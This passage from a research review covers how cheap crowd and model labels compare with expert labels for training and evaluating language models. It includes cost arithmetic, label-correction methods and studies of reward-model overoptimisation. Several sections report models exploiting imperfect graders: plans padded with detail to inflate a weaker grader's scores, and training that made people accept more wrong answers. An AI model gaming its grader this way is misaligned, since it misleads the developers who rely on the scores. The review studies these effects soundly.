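The students were not senior experts, but they had learned the categories the researchers wanted to apply. The researchers measured accuracy only on texts where two students agreed, which was 79% of the time on average. Leaving out the disputed texts probably raised the scores of both ChatGPT and the crowd.

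ChatGPT was also unreliable on some tasks. It judged relevance correctly for 81% of news articles and 83% of tweets by members of the US Congress, but only 59% of tweets from 2023. It often misclassified tweets about the suspension of particular users, for which the instructions gave no example. With its randomness setting turned down, two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 97% of the time across all the tasks, so asking it again would have corrected few of its mistakes.

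*A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes similar results from other teams. In one study, GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one of three classification tasks and matched them on the other two. In another, freely available models beat Mechanical Turk workers. These raters were labelling text written by people, so there was no polished chatbot answer to sway them. Comparing these studies with the chatbot evaluations suggests that this difference matters, but none of them isolated its effect.

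When raters do have to judge a chatbot's claims, a search engine can supply what they don't know. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) is an automatic fact-checker that runs five searches for each claim in a long answer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compared it with three people who checked each claim with full internet access. SAFE matched their majority verdict 84.5% of the time. An older program, FActScore, matched it only 70.0% of the time, mainly because its sources covered too little. The study's own program, BAFE, which searched Wikipedia first and used Google as a fallback, matched it 89.3% of the time with one search per claim.

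More searching evidently did not guarantee better verdicts. SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicate results, and the researchers suspect that irrelevant results interfered with its verdicts. The difference between the programs suggests that access to suitable sources helps, but the programs also differ in other ways, so this was not a controlled test of access.

The three people agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.77), so their judgments are a reasonable reference for claims that anyone can look up. They would be less useful for claims that take professional training to assess. The programs' agreement rates are not corrected for chance, so they may overstate the programs' accuracy if most of the claims were true.

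Searching also raises the cost of model labels. SAFE took 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which studies machine-written misinformation, estimates that using an agent to fact-check an article by GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs around 17 or 18 cents, about 13 times the cost of generating the article. Web searches account for roughly two-thirds of the fact-checking cost.

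### A small amount of human checking

People can use the same tools to check a sample of labels and let models handle the rest. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collecting 40 million pairwise preferences from public sources and keeping 26 million to train a family of reward models.

In the first of two stages, the researchers had people verify a small set of pairs and model judges label a larger set. They trained a reward model on the larger set and tested it on the verified pairs. They then looked for new pairs that resembled the ones it got wrong, and had model judges label them using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. They repeated this eight times and accumulated about a million pairs. In the second stage, the resulting reward model and another trained only on verified pairs helped filter millions more, with no further human work.

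Several experiments tested which parts of this process mattered. Filtering the data with model judges raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Giving the model judges examples of similar pairs that people had labelled added 0.9 points.

The gain depended heavily on what the people had to work with. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points. Adding a model's notes on what a good answer required increased the gain to 1.1 points. Under the full procedure, which required them to look up factual claims and have code run, the gain was 3.2 points. The same people labelled all three sets of pairs, and the sets alone produced scores within 0.6 points of one another. The smallest gain could therefore be noise, but the largest is good evidence that tools and detailed instructions improve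 human labels. The experiment changed both at once, so it doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not make the reward model better than one trained on the small starting set. Random errors should have averaged out over so many pairs, so probably either the public labels contained shared biases or many of the pairs added little new information. Swapping the winner and loser in the discarded pairs and adding them to the training data raised the largest Llama-based model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6.

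The improvement also appeared in tests designed to separate correctness from style. Here are the results of an earlier Skywork reward model and the new one, both based on the same 8B Llama model:

| Test | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming) | 62.9% | 80.0% |
| RM-Bench, hardest differences in style | 49.3% | 86.5% |

These scores show that the new model was better at picking the right answer, including when the wrong answer had the more appealing style. OpenAI's o3-mini still did better on JudgeBench, scoring 86.2% at its highest setting.

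Another way to save human effort is to send people only the items that a model is likely to get wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, first had a language model label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. For each pair, they then calculated

Δ = *r*(labelled winner) − *r*(labelled loser)

where *r* is the reward model's score. A large positive Δ means that the label fits the patterns the reward model has learned, so the researchers treated it as probably right. A Δ near zero or below suggests a hard pair or a mistake. People labelled pairs from this uncertain region. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly disagreed with the label, the method reversed the label automatically. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the improved labels and repeated the process.

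Xu and colleagues report that, on Anthropic's conversations and the Reddit summaries, the method matched the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work. They compared against the existing human labels in those collections, so the result shows how little human work is needed to reproduce ordinary raters' choices. Experts did not check the results. Models trained on the resulting data outperformed models trained on all the human labels.

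The method is vulnerable to errors that the labelling model makes consistently. The reward model would learn such an error and give the affected pairs a high Δ, which would keep them away from human raters. As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues had people check a sample of the apparently easy pairs, less than 0.1% of the data. With 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 checks. If the labelling model chose the answer containing a popular misconception in 3% of the easy pairs, the check would find about three mistakes, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

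A few expert labels can also improve a model judge. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) fine-tuned a small judge on 93 answers that physicians had scored. On a test of diagnostic reasoning, its agreement with physicians rose from 46% to 61%, and its kappa from 0.62 to 0.80. This version of kappa evidently gives partial credit for near misses, since ordinary kappa can't exceed the rate of agreement. The 93 answers covered only two medical cases, so the judge probably learned how physicians apply the scoring scale rather than much new medicine. Mukherjee and colleagues had gained far less from fine-tuning judges on human scores, but they used general health questions in Indian languages, and the two studies differ too much to show why the gains differed.

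### Rubrics that models wrote and graded

Several teams have trained models on rubric scores from model judges. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports strong gains in medicine and science, but GPT-4o mini did the scoring, so both the training and the evaluation relied on model judgments. In that study, rubrics written for each request did better than a fixed list of general criteria. This comparison isolates the benefit of specific criteria, though only as measured by GPT-4o mini's scores.

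Two medical studies came closer to an expert check by testing their models against criteria that physicians had written. *Rubricon* (2026) trained copies of a 9B Qwen model on rubrics from different generators, keeping everything else the same. The copy trained on Rubricon's rubrics scored higher than the copy trained on a rival system's at every stage tested. However, the same Gemini model graded the answers during training and in the final test, so a copy that had learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes could have benefited from them again.

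*Health-SCORE* (2026) also trained with its own rubrics and tested with criteria set by physicians, using GPT-4.1 to decide whether each answer met them. On more than 60,000 such decisions, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of seven subject areas, which is some reason to trust it in this role. However, no physician judged the trained model's answers in this test.

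In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had experts judge the research plans their model wrote. They used a language model to extract research goals from published papers, along with ten requirements that a good plan for each goal should meet. A 30B Qwen model then wrote the plans. An unchanged copy of it graded each plan, and the reward was the share of requirements the plan met.

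Twenty-five machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared plans from before and after this training. The comparisons covered 100 goals, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes per comparison.

| What the experts judged | Trained model's win rate |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Expected research outcome | 73.4% |
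| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model on 31 goals and the original on two. The experts had not written the rubrics, but they judged 84% of the requirements to be at least necessary for a good plan. The average score rose modestly, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The experts judged only the plans, so the 73.4% for expected outcomes is still a prediction. Si and colleagues had found that experts' high expectations of AI research proposals disappeared after other researchers carried out the proposals.

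*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest expert preference for a trained model. The Google team trained a medical chatbot on 57,000 simulated cases, with a language model playing the patient. An automatic grader scored each consultation for diagnosis, treatment, communication and safety. Board-certified clinicians then compared the trained chatbot with the original on 97 cases, without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained one in 87.6% of them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 93%.

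The clinicians were most impressed by how completely the chatbot gathered information (90.7%) and less impressed by its treatment plans (75.3%). Blinding prevented them from favouring a chatbot by name, but it doesn't rule out that they helped design the rubric. The patients were simulated, and Liévin and colleagues say trials with real patients are still necessary.

In both studies the grader had information that the model lacked. Goel and colleagues' grader had requirements taken from a finished paper, and the medical grader had the details of the case that the chatbot had to work out. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, by contrast, the reward model did not have access to the story, and after training, people accepted more of the model's wrong answers. This suggests that it matters more for a grader to be well informed than to be an expert, though the studies differ in many other ways.

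Goel and colleagues partly tested this by training a smaller model on general guidelines alone, without the specific requirements. Its plans met 20.9% of the requirements on new goals, compared with 29.7% after the full training. But the test favoured the full training, because Claude 4 Sonnet scored the plans with the same type of rubric that the full training had used. No experts compared the two versions.

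### How far to train on cheap labels

Training for too long on feedback from even a useful grader can make a model's answers worse. Bai and colleagues found that too much training made their chatbot overly harsh towards users or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", so they rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. They also found that a judge that reasoned before choosing nearly always gave its verdict close to 100% confidence, and that limiting this confidence to between 40% and 60% led to less extreme answers. They judged these improvements by reading the outputs and did not report a separate expert test.

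A reward model learns from outputs that the language model wrote before training, so it may grade later outputs less well. Lee and colleagues removed the reward model and had the labelling model score each new output directly. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time. They may have preferred them because the scores were based on current outputs, or because no information was lost in training a reward model on another model's labels. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate the two explanations.

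Goel and colleagues saw a gain become false as training progressed. The model's copy kept giving its plans higher scores, but after about 120 steps these began to diverge from the scores given by Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model not used in the training. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. The researchers therefore used the version from step 100. They had also limited plans to 750 words, because early versions had grown much longer to satisfy more requirements. Experts evaluated only plans from step 100, so the study doesn't show whether they would have rejected later ones.

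Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during training, but this does not always help. When Goel and colleagues removed the penalty from a smaller model's training, the share of requirements the model met rose from 23.3% to 29.7%, as judged by Claude.

The grading on one criterion went wrong even before the researchers stopped training. The model's copy rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude rated them as less efficient. The experts' low scores for feasibility agreed with Claude's ratings. Claude could provide this warning because it was stronger than the model being trained. The researchers note that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to consult and would need human experts for these checks as well.

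## What a cheap label is worth beside an expert label

Developers who need expert labels have to decide how many to buy and whether cheap labels can replace some of them. If cheap raters make independent errors, a few of their labels can match one expert label. If they share a bias, adding more of their labels does not help, but a small set of expert labels can be used to correct the cheap ones.

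### Votes needed to match one expert

Suppose that *n* raters, an odd number, each give the right verdict with probability *a*, and that their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) · *a*ᵏ · (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the raters are right. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of nine 90%. Nine such raters can therefore replace an expert who is right 90% of the time. If each rater is right only 60% of the time, it takes about 40.

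Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, compared Mechanical Turk workers with experts on five language tasks. In one task, raters scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers collected ten workers' scores for each headline, averaged them in groups of different sizes, and measured how well the averages correlated with the experts' scores. On average, four workers matched one expert, but the number varied a lot:

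| What they scored | One expert | Ten workers | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Positive or negative | 0.759 | 0.844 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.689 | More than 10 |

The standard formula for the correlation of averaged ratings reproduces the results for anger and joy almost exactly. It suggests that about 15 workers would have matched an expert on fear.

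Snow and colleagues also used a small number of expert labels to estimate each worker's reliability, and gave the more reliable workers more weight. In the simplest version of this method, a worker who is right with probability *a* gets a weight of log(*a*/(1 − *a*)). A worker who is right 90% of the time then counts 2.6 times as much as one who is right 70% of the time, and a worker who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. Weighting the votes raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and by 3.4 points when they judged which of two events came first.

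These tasks suited generalist raters, because anyone who reads a headline has what they need to judge its mood.

### Label prices

Snow and colleagues paid $2 for 7,000 emotion scores. Counting four workers' scores as one expert score, a dollar bought the equivalent of 875 expert scores. Model labels cost more in 2023. *JudgeLM* (2023) reported spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements from GPT-4, or about four cents each.

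Expert labels are far more expensive. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a test of how well models judge answers about images, Meta's researchers paid $250 an hour for experts in mathematics or one of 30 college subjects. If each label takes six minutes, it costs $25, more than 600 times the price of a GPT-4 judgement in 2023.

The mathematics and college questions already had official answers, but the experts also read the models' reasoning and found flaws that checking the answers alone would have missed. So many responses with the right final answer had flaws that the researchers discarded about 40% of the remaining examples.

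### What $5,000 buys

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's outputs are right. A cheap label costs $0.50, an expert label costs $25, and cheap raters approve 10 percentage points too many outputs. These figures are invented. The example also assumes that experts are right on average, although real experts also make mistakes.

If about half the outputs are right, a single verdict has a standard deviation of about 0.5, or 50 percentage points. The typical error of an average of *n* labels, in points, is then

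typical error = √(bias² + 50²/*n*)

| Budget | Cheap labels | Typical error | Expert labels | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 200 | 10.6 points | 4 | 25.0 points |
| $625 | 1,250 | 10.1 points | 25 | 10.0 points |
| $5,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 points | 200 | 3.5 points |
| $50,000 | 100,000 | 10.0 points | 2,000 | 1.1 points |

Cheap labels are the better purchase only if the developer can afford fewer than about 25 expert labels. If the bias were only 2 points, cheap labels would be better for budgets up to $15,000, which buys about 600 expert labels. The choice therefore depends on the size of the bias, which the developer cannot learn from cheap labels alone.

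Evidence suggests that inconsistent raters can skew average scores in one direction. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets in which people had rated identical or similar items more than once. One person rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100. If the inconsistency were purely random, inconsistent raters would give the same scores as everyone else on average. But when people rated how harmful requests were, the more consistent half gave scores 13.2 points higher on a 100-point scale. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

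The study had no reference labels for harm, so it does not show which raters were closer to the truth. The scale may also explain part of the difference, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen raters for it before hiring them.

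A bias that is the same for every model does not affect their ranking. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge can rank models in the reverse of the correct order when the models are more accurate than the judge. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and is graded against the judge's answers, 80 of which are right. Model A gets those 80 questions right and 5 of the others, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 of the others. On the questions the judge got wrong, a model scores a point only if it makes the same mistake. Model A therefore scores 80 + 15 = 95, and the better model B scores 80 + 5 = 85.

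Real models' errors overlap less neatly, but the problem remains. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU. Although 79% of these answers were right, grading against them greatly changed the order of ten leading models in the ranking. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but chose its wrong answers at random, left the ranking almost unchanged.

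A judge that usually agrees with the reference labels can still rank two models wrongly. If it agrees 85% of the time, it could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without further information, its ranking of two models is certain only if its scores for them differ by more than 30 points.

### Correcting cheap labels with expert ones

A developer can estimate the bias by having experts judge a random sample of the outputs that the cheap raters judged. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, in *Prediction-powered inference* (2023), developed a general method for this. For an average, the basic version is

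corrected average = cheap average on all outputs − (cheap average on the sample − expert average on the sample)

Suppose cheap raters approve 72% of 10,000 outputs. On a random sample of 200, they approve 70% and the experts approve 60%. The estimated bias is 10 points, so the corrected average is 62%.

The method does not require the cheap labels to be accurate, but experts must label a random sample of the outputs. If they saw only the easiest outputs, they would probably underestimate the bias. The developer also needs a new sample for each model.

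Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on scientific data, with machine-learning predictions as the cheap labels. Confidence intervals based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value in every test. The corrected method needed fewer reference labels than the usual approach, which ignores the predictions:

| What the researchers wanted to show | Labels without predictions | Labels with predictions |
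|---|---|---|
| More than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms | 449 | 189 |
| Some protein modifications are more common in disordered regions | 799 | 316 |
| The Amazon lost forest between 2000 and 2015 | 35 | 21 |
| Typical expression of a yeast gene exceeds a set level | 900 | 764 |

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead uses the rates at which a judge approves right and wrong outputs, and allows those rates to vary between kinds of output.

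### How far cheap labels stretch expert ones

The saving depends on how closely the cheap labels track the expert ones. Suppose the developer has so many cheap labels that their overall average, *M*, is practically exact. Experts judge a random sample of *n* outputs, on which the expert labels average *E* and the cheap labels average *C*.

If *C* is higher than *M*, the sample happens to contain more outputs than usual that cheap raters like. If experts tend to like the same outputs, *E* is probably a little too high as well. The developer can adjust for this:

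estimate = *E* − λ(*C* − *M*)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic correction above. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, because *C* − *M* averages zero over repeated samples. The variance of the estimate is

(σ_E² − 2λρσ_Eσ_C + λ²σ_C²) / *n*

where σ_E and σ_C are the standard deviations of single expert and cheap labels, and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ_E/σ_C. Substituting this value gives

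σ_E²(1 − ρ²) / *n*

With expert labels alone, the variance would be σ_E²/*n*. Each expert label therefore does the work of 1/(1 − ρ²) expert labels:

| Correlation, ρ | What one expert label is worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |

The bias does not appear in this formula, because the expert sample removes it. A judge that is too generous can still be useful if it gives higher scores to better outputs. In Wen and colleagues' pilot study, hurried raters' verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.49 with correctness. Adding such verdicts would make each expert label worth about 1.3 expert labels used alone.

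Training can make cheap labels less useful. If half the outputs are right, and a rater approves 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, the rater's approval has a correlation of 0.41 with correctness. Adding these cheap labels makes each expert label worth 1.2 expert labels alone. If training makes the wrong outputs more convincing, so that the rater approves 65% of them, the correlation falls to 0.17 and each expert label is worth only 1.03, which means the cheap labels add almost nothing.

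The same arithmetic gives cheap labels a value in dollars. Suppose that a developer has bought 200 expert labels at $25 each. The next table shows how much it would cost to get the same improvement in precision by buying more expert labels instead of cheap ones:

| Cheap labels | Their cost at $0.50 | Their value if ρ = 0.5 | Their value if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $500 | $1,250 | $5,250 |
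| 10,000 | $5,000 | $1,620 | $8,410 |
| Unlimited | – | $1,670 | $8,890 |

The first thousand cheap labels are worth more than they cost at either correlation. The next nine thousand cost $4,500 but add only $370 or $3,160 in value, depending on the correlation, because the small number of expert labels then limits precision.

With a total budget of $5,000, the developer could buy 180 expert labels and 1,000 cheap ones. The typical error would be 3.3 points at a correlation of 0.5 or 2.6 points at 0.8, compared with 3.5 points for expert labels alone. These figures assume that the developer knows the best λ, but in practice the developer has to estimate it from the same small sample.

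### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better than this one with the same data if the labels are binary, the samples are random and the method uses the judge as a black box. They then asked how high the correlation can be when a judge evaluates a model at least as good as itself.

Let *b* be the share of the model's outputs that are right, and let *g* be the share of outputs on which the judge's verdict agrees with the reference label. The theorem says that

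if 0.5 ≤ *g* ≤ *b*, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

Since 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, an expert label can be worth at most two, however many cheap labels the developer buys.

A high agreement rate does not remove the limit. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. A judge that approves everything agrees with the experts on 900 answers but provides no information. A second judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 100 right ones. It also agrees with the experts on 900 answers, but its correlation with them is 0.67, so each expert label used with this judge is worth 1.8 expert labels used alone.

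When judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, the condition *g* ≤ *b* is a natural way to describe a judge that is no better than the model. On yes-or-no questions, *g* is the judge's accuracy. But judging can be much easier, for instance when the judge has a reliable reference answer, and then the limit may not apply. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could therefore make one expert label worth up to four.

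The condition also fails for many comparisons between closely matched models. There *b* is the new model's win rate, which might be 50%, while *g*, the judge's rate of agreement with people, might be 70%, as it was for GPT-4 in such comparisons in 2023. The saving is still small. If the judge's errors favour neither model, the correlation is 2*g* − 1, or 0.4, and an expert label combined with the judge's labels is worth about 1.2 expert labels alone. The judge would need to agree with experts about 85% of the time to double the value of their labels.

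Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving in expert labels for real models. On MMLU, it stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-bench, where GPT-4's verdicts stood in for experts' preferences, it was below two for all six models. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving, but it was still less than twofold when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem does not depend on which models are used, and it also applies to crowd workers.

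Doubling the value of each expert label is worthwhile when a label costs $25. But a developer who would otherwise need 1,000 expert labels would still have to buy at least 500.

### Why training is harsher than measurement

When a developer uses cheap labels only to evaluate a model, collecting more of them doesn't change their bias. But if the model is trained on them, it can learn to produce more of the outputs that raters overrate.

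Cheap labels can be good training data when nothing exploits their errors. Snow and colleagues trained a simple program to predict the emotions in headlines from their words. For five of the seven scores, a program trained on one set of workers' labels did better than one trained on a single expert's labels. The researchers suggest this was because several workers contributed to each set, so their individual biases partly cancelled out. But nobody was rewriting headlines to get high scores from the program, whereas training a language model on a reward model changes its answers to raise their scores.

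In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the reference because human labels would have cost too much. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these choices. They then optimised a language model's answers for a smaller reward model's score and checked the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

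One method was to keep the highest-scoring of *n* answers, known as best-of-*n* sampling. Gao and colleagues used a measure called KL divergence to describe how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's usual ones:

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

With *d* = √KL, the true reward, as measured by the large reward model, followed the formula

true reward = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the small reward model's errors cancel the gain. The derivative is α − 2β*d*, so the true reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β), with a value of α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the whole gain has disappeared. The table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25:

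| Answers to choose from, *n* | *d* | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, the best of 60,000 answers is hardly better than the best of four. Someone looking only at the small reward model's scores would not notice, because the top score rises on average as the number of answers grows. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it predicted the results well for up to 60,000.

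Reinforcement learning also made the true reward rise and then fall, with a slightly different formula:

true reward = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at ln *d* = α/β − 1. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so *d* is not a fair basis for comparing the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared them by the small reward model's score instead, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

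Random errors in a reward model's scores would not normally make quality fall. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with the same variance. On average, half of any increase in the score is then a real increase in quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better in the training data, but the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

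With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models did little better than guessing. Beyond that, additional comparisons raised the true reward and both delayed and reduced overoptimisation. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times did not. The reference model always chose the answer it scored higher, so its labels contained no random error. Human raters are less consistent, so a developer using their labels would probably need more than 2,000.

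The experiment doesn't test the main danger of cheap labels, which is that the labels themselves can be wrong. The large reward model's choices were correct by definition, so the decline came only from the smaller models' failure to copy them. Gao and colleagues note that people's labels can also differ from what people want, and a model that copied those labels perfectly would also copy their mistakes.

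Better labels can reduce that second problem. In the Skywork project, labels that people made after looking up facts and having code run improved a reward model much more than quick labels from the same people. However, that comparison tested the reward model on benchmarks and did not measure how much optimisation it could withstand.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended this research to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

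Developers can also collect new labels as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing reinforcement learning into *k* equal rounds, each with a new reward model, would add β*d* ln *k* to the true reward. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. New labels would teach the reward model about kinds of output it had not seen. But if they came from the same cheap raters, they would repeat any bias those raters share, so the developer would still need experts to judge some of the newest outputs.
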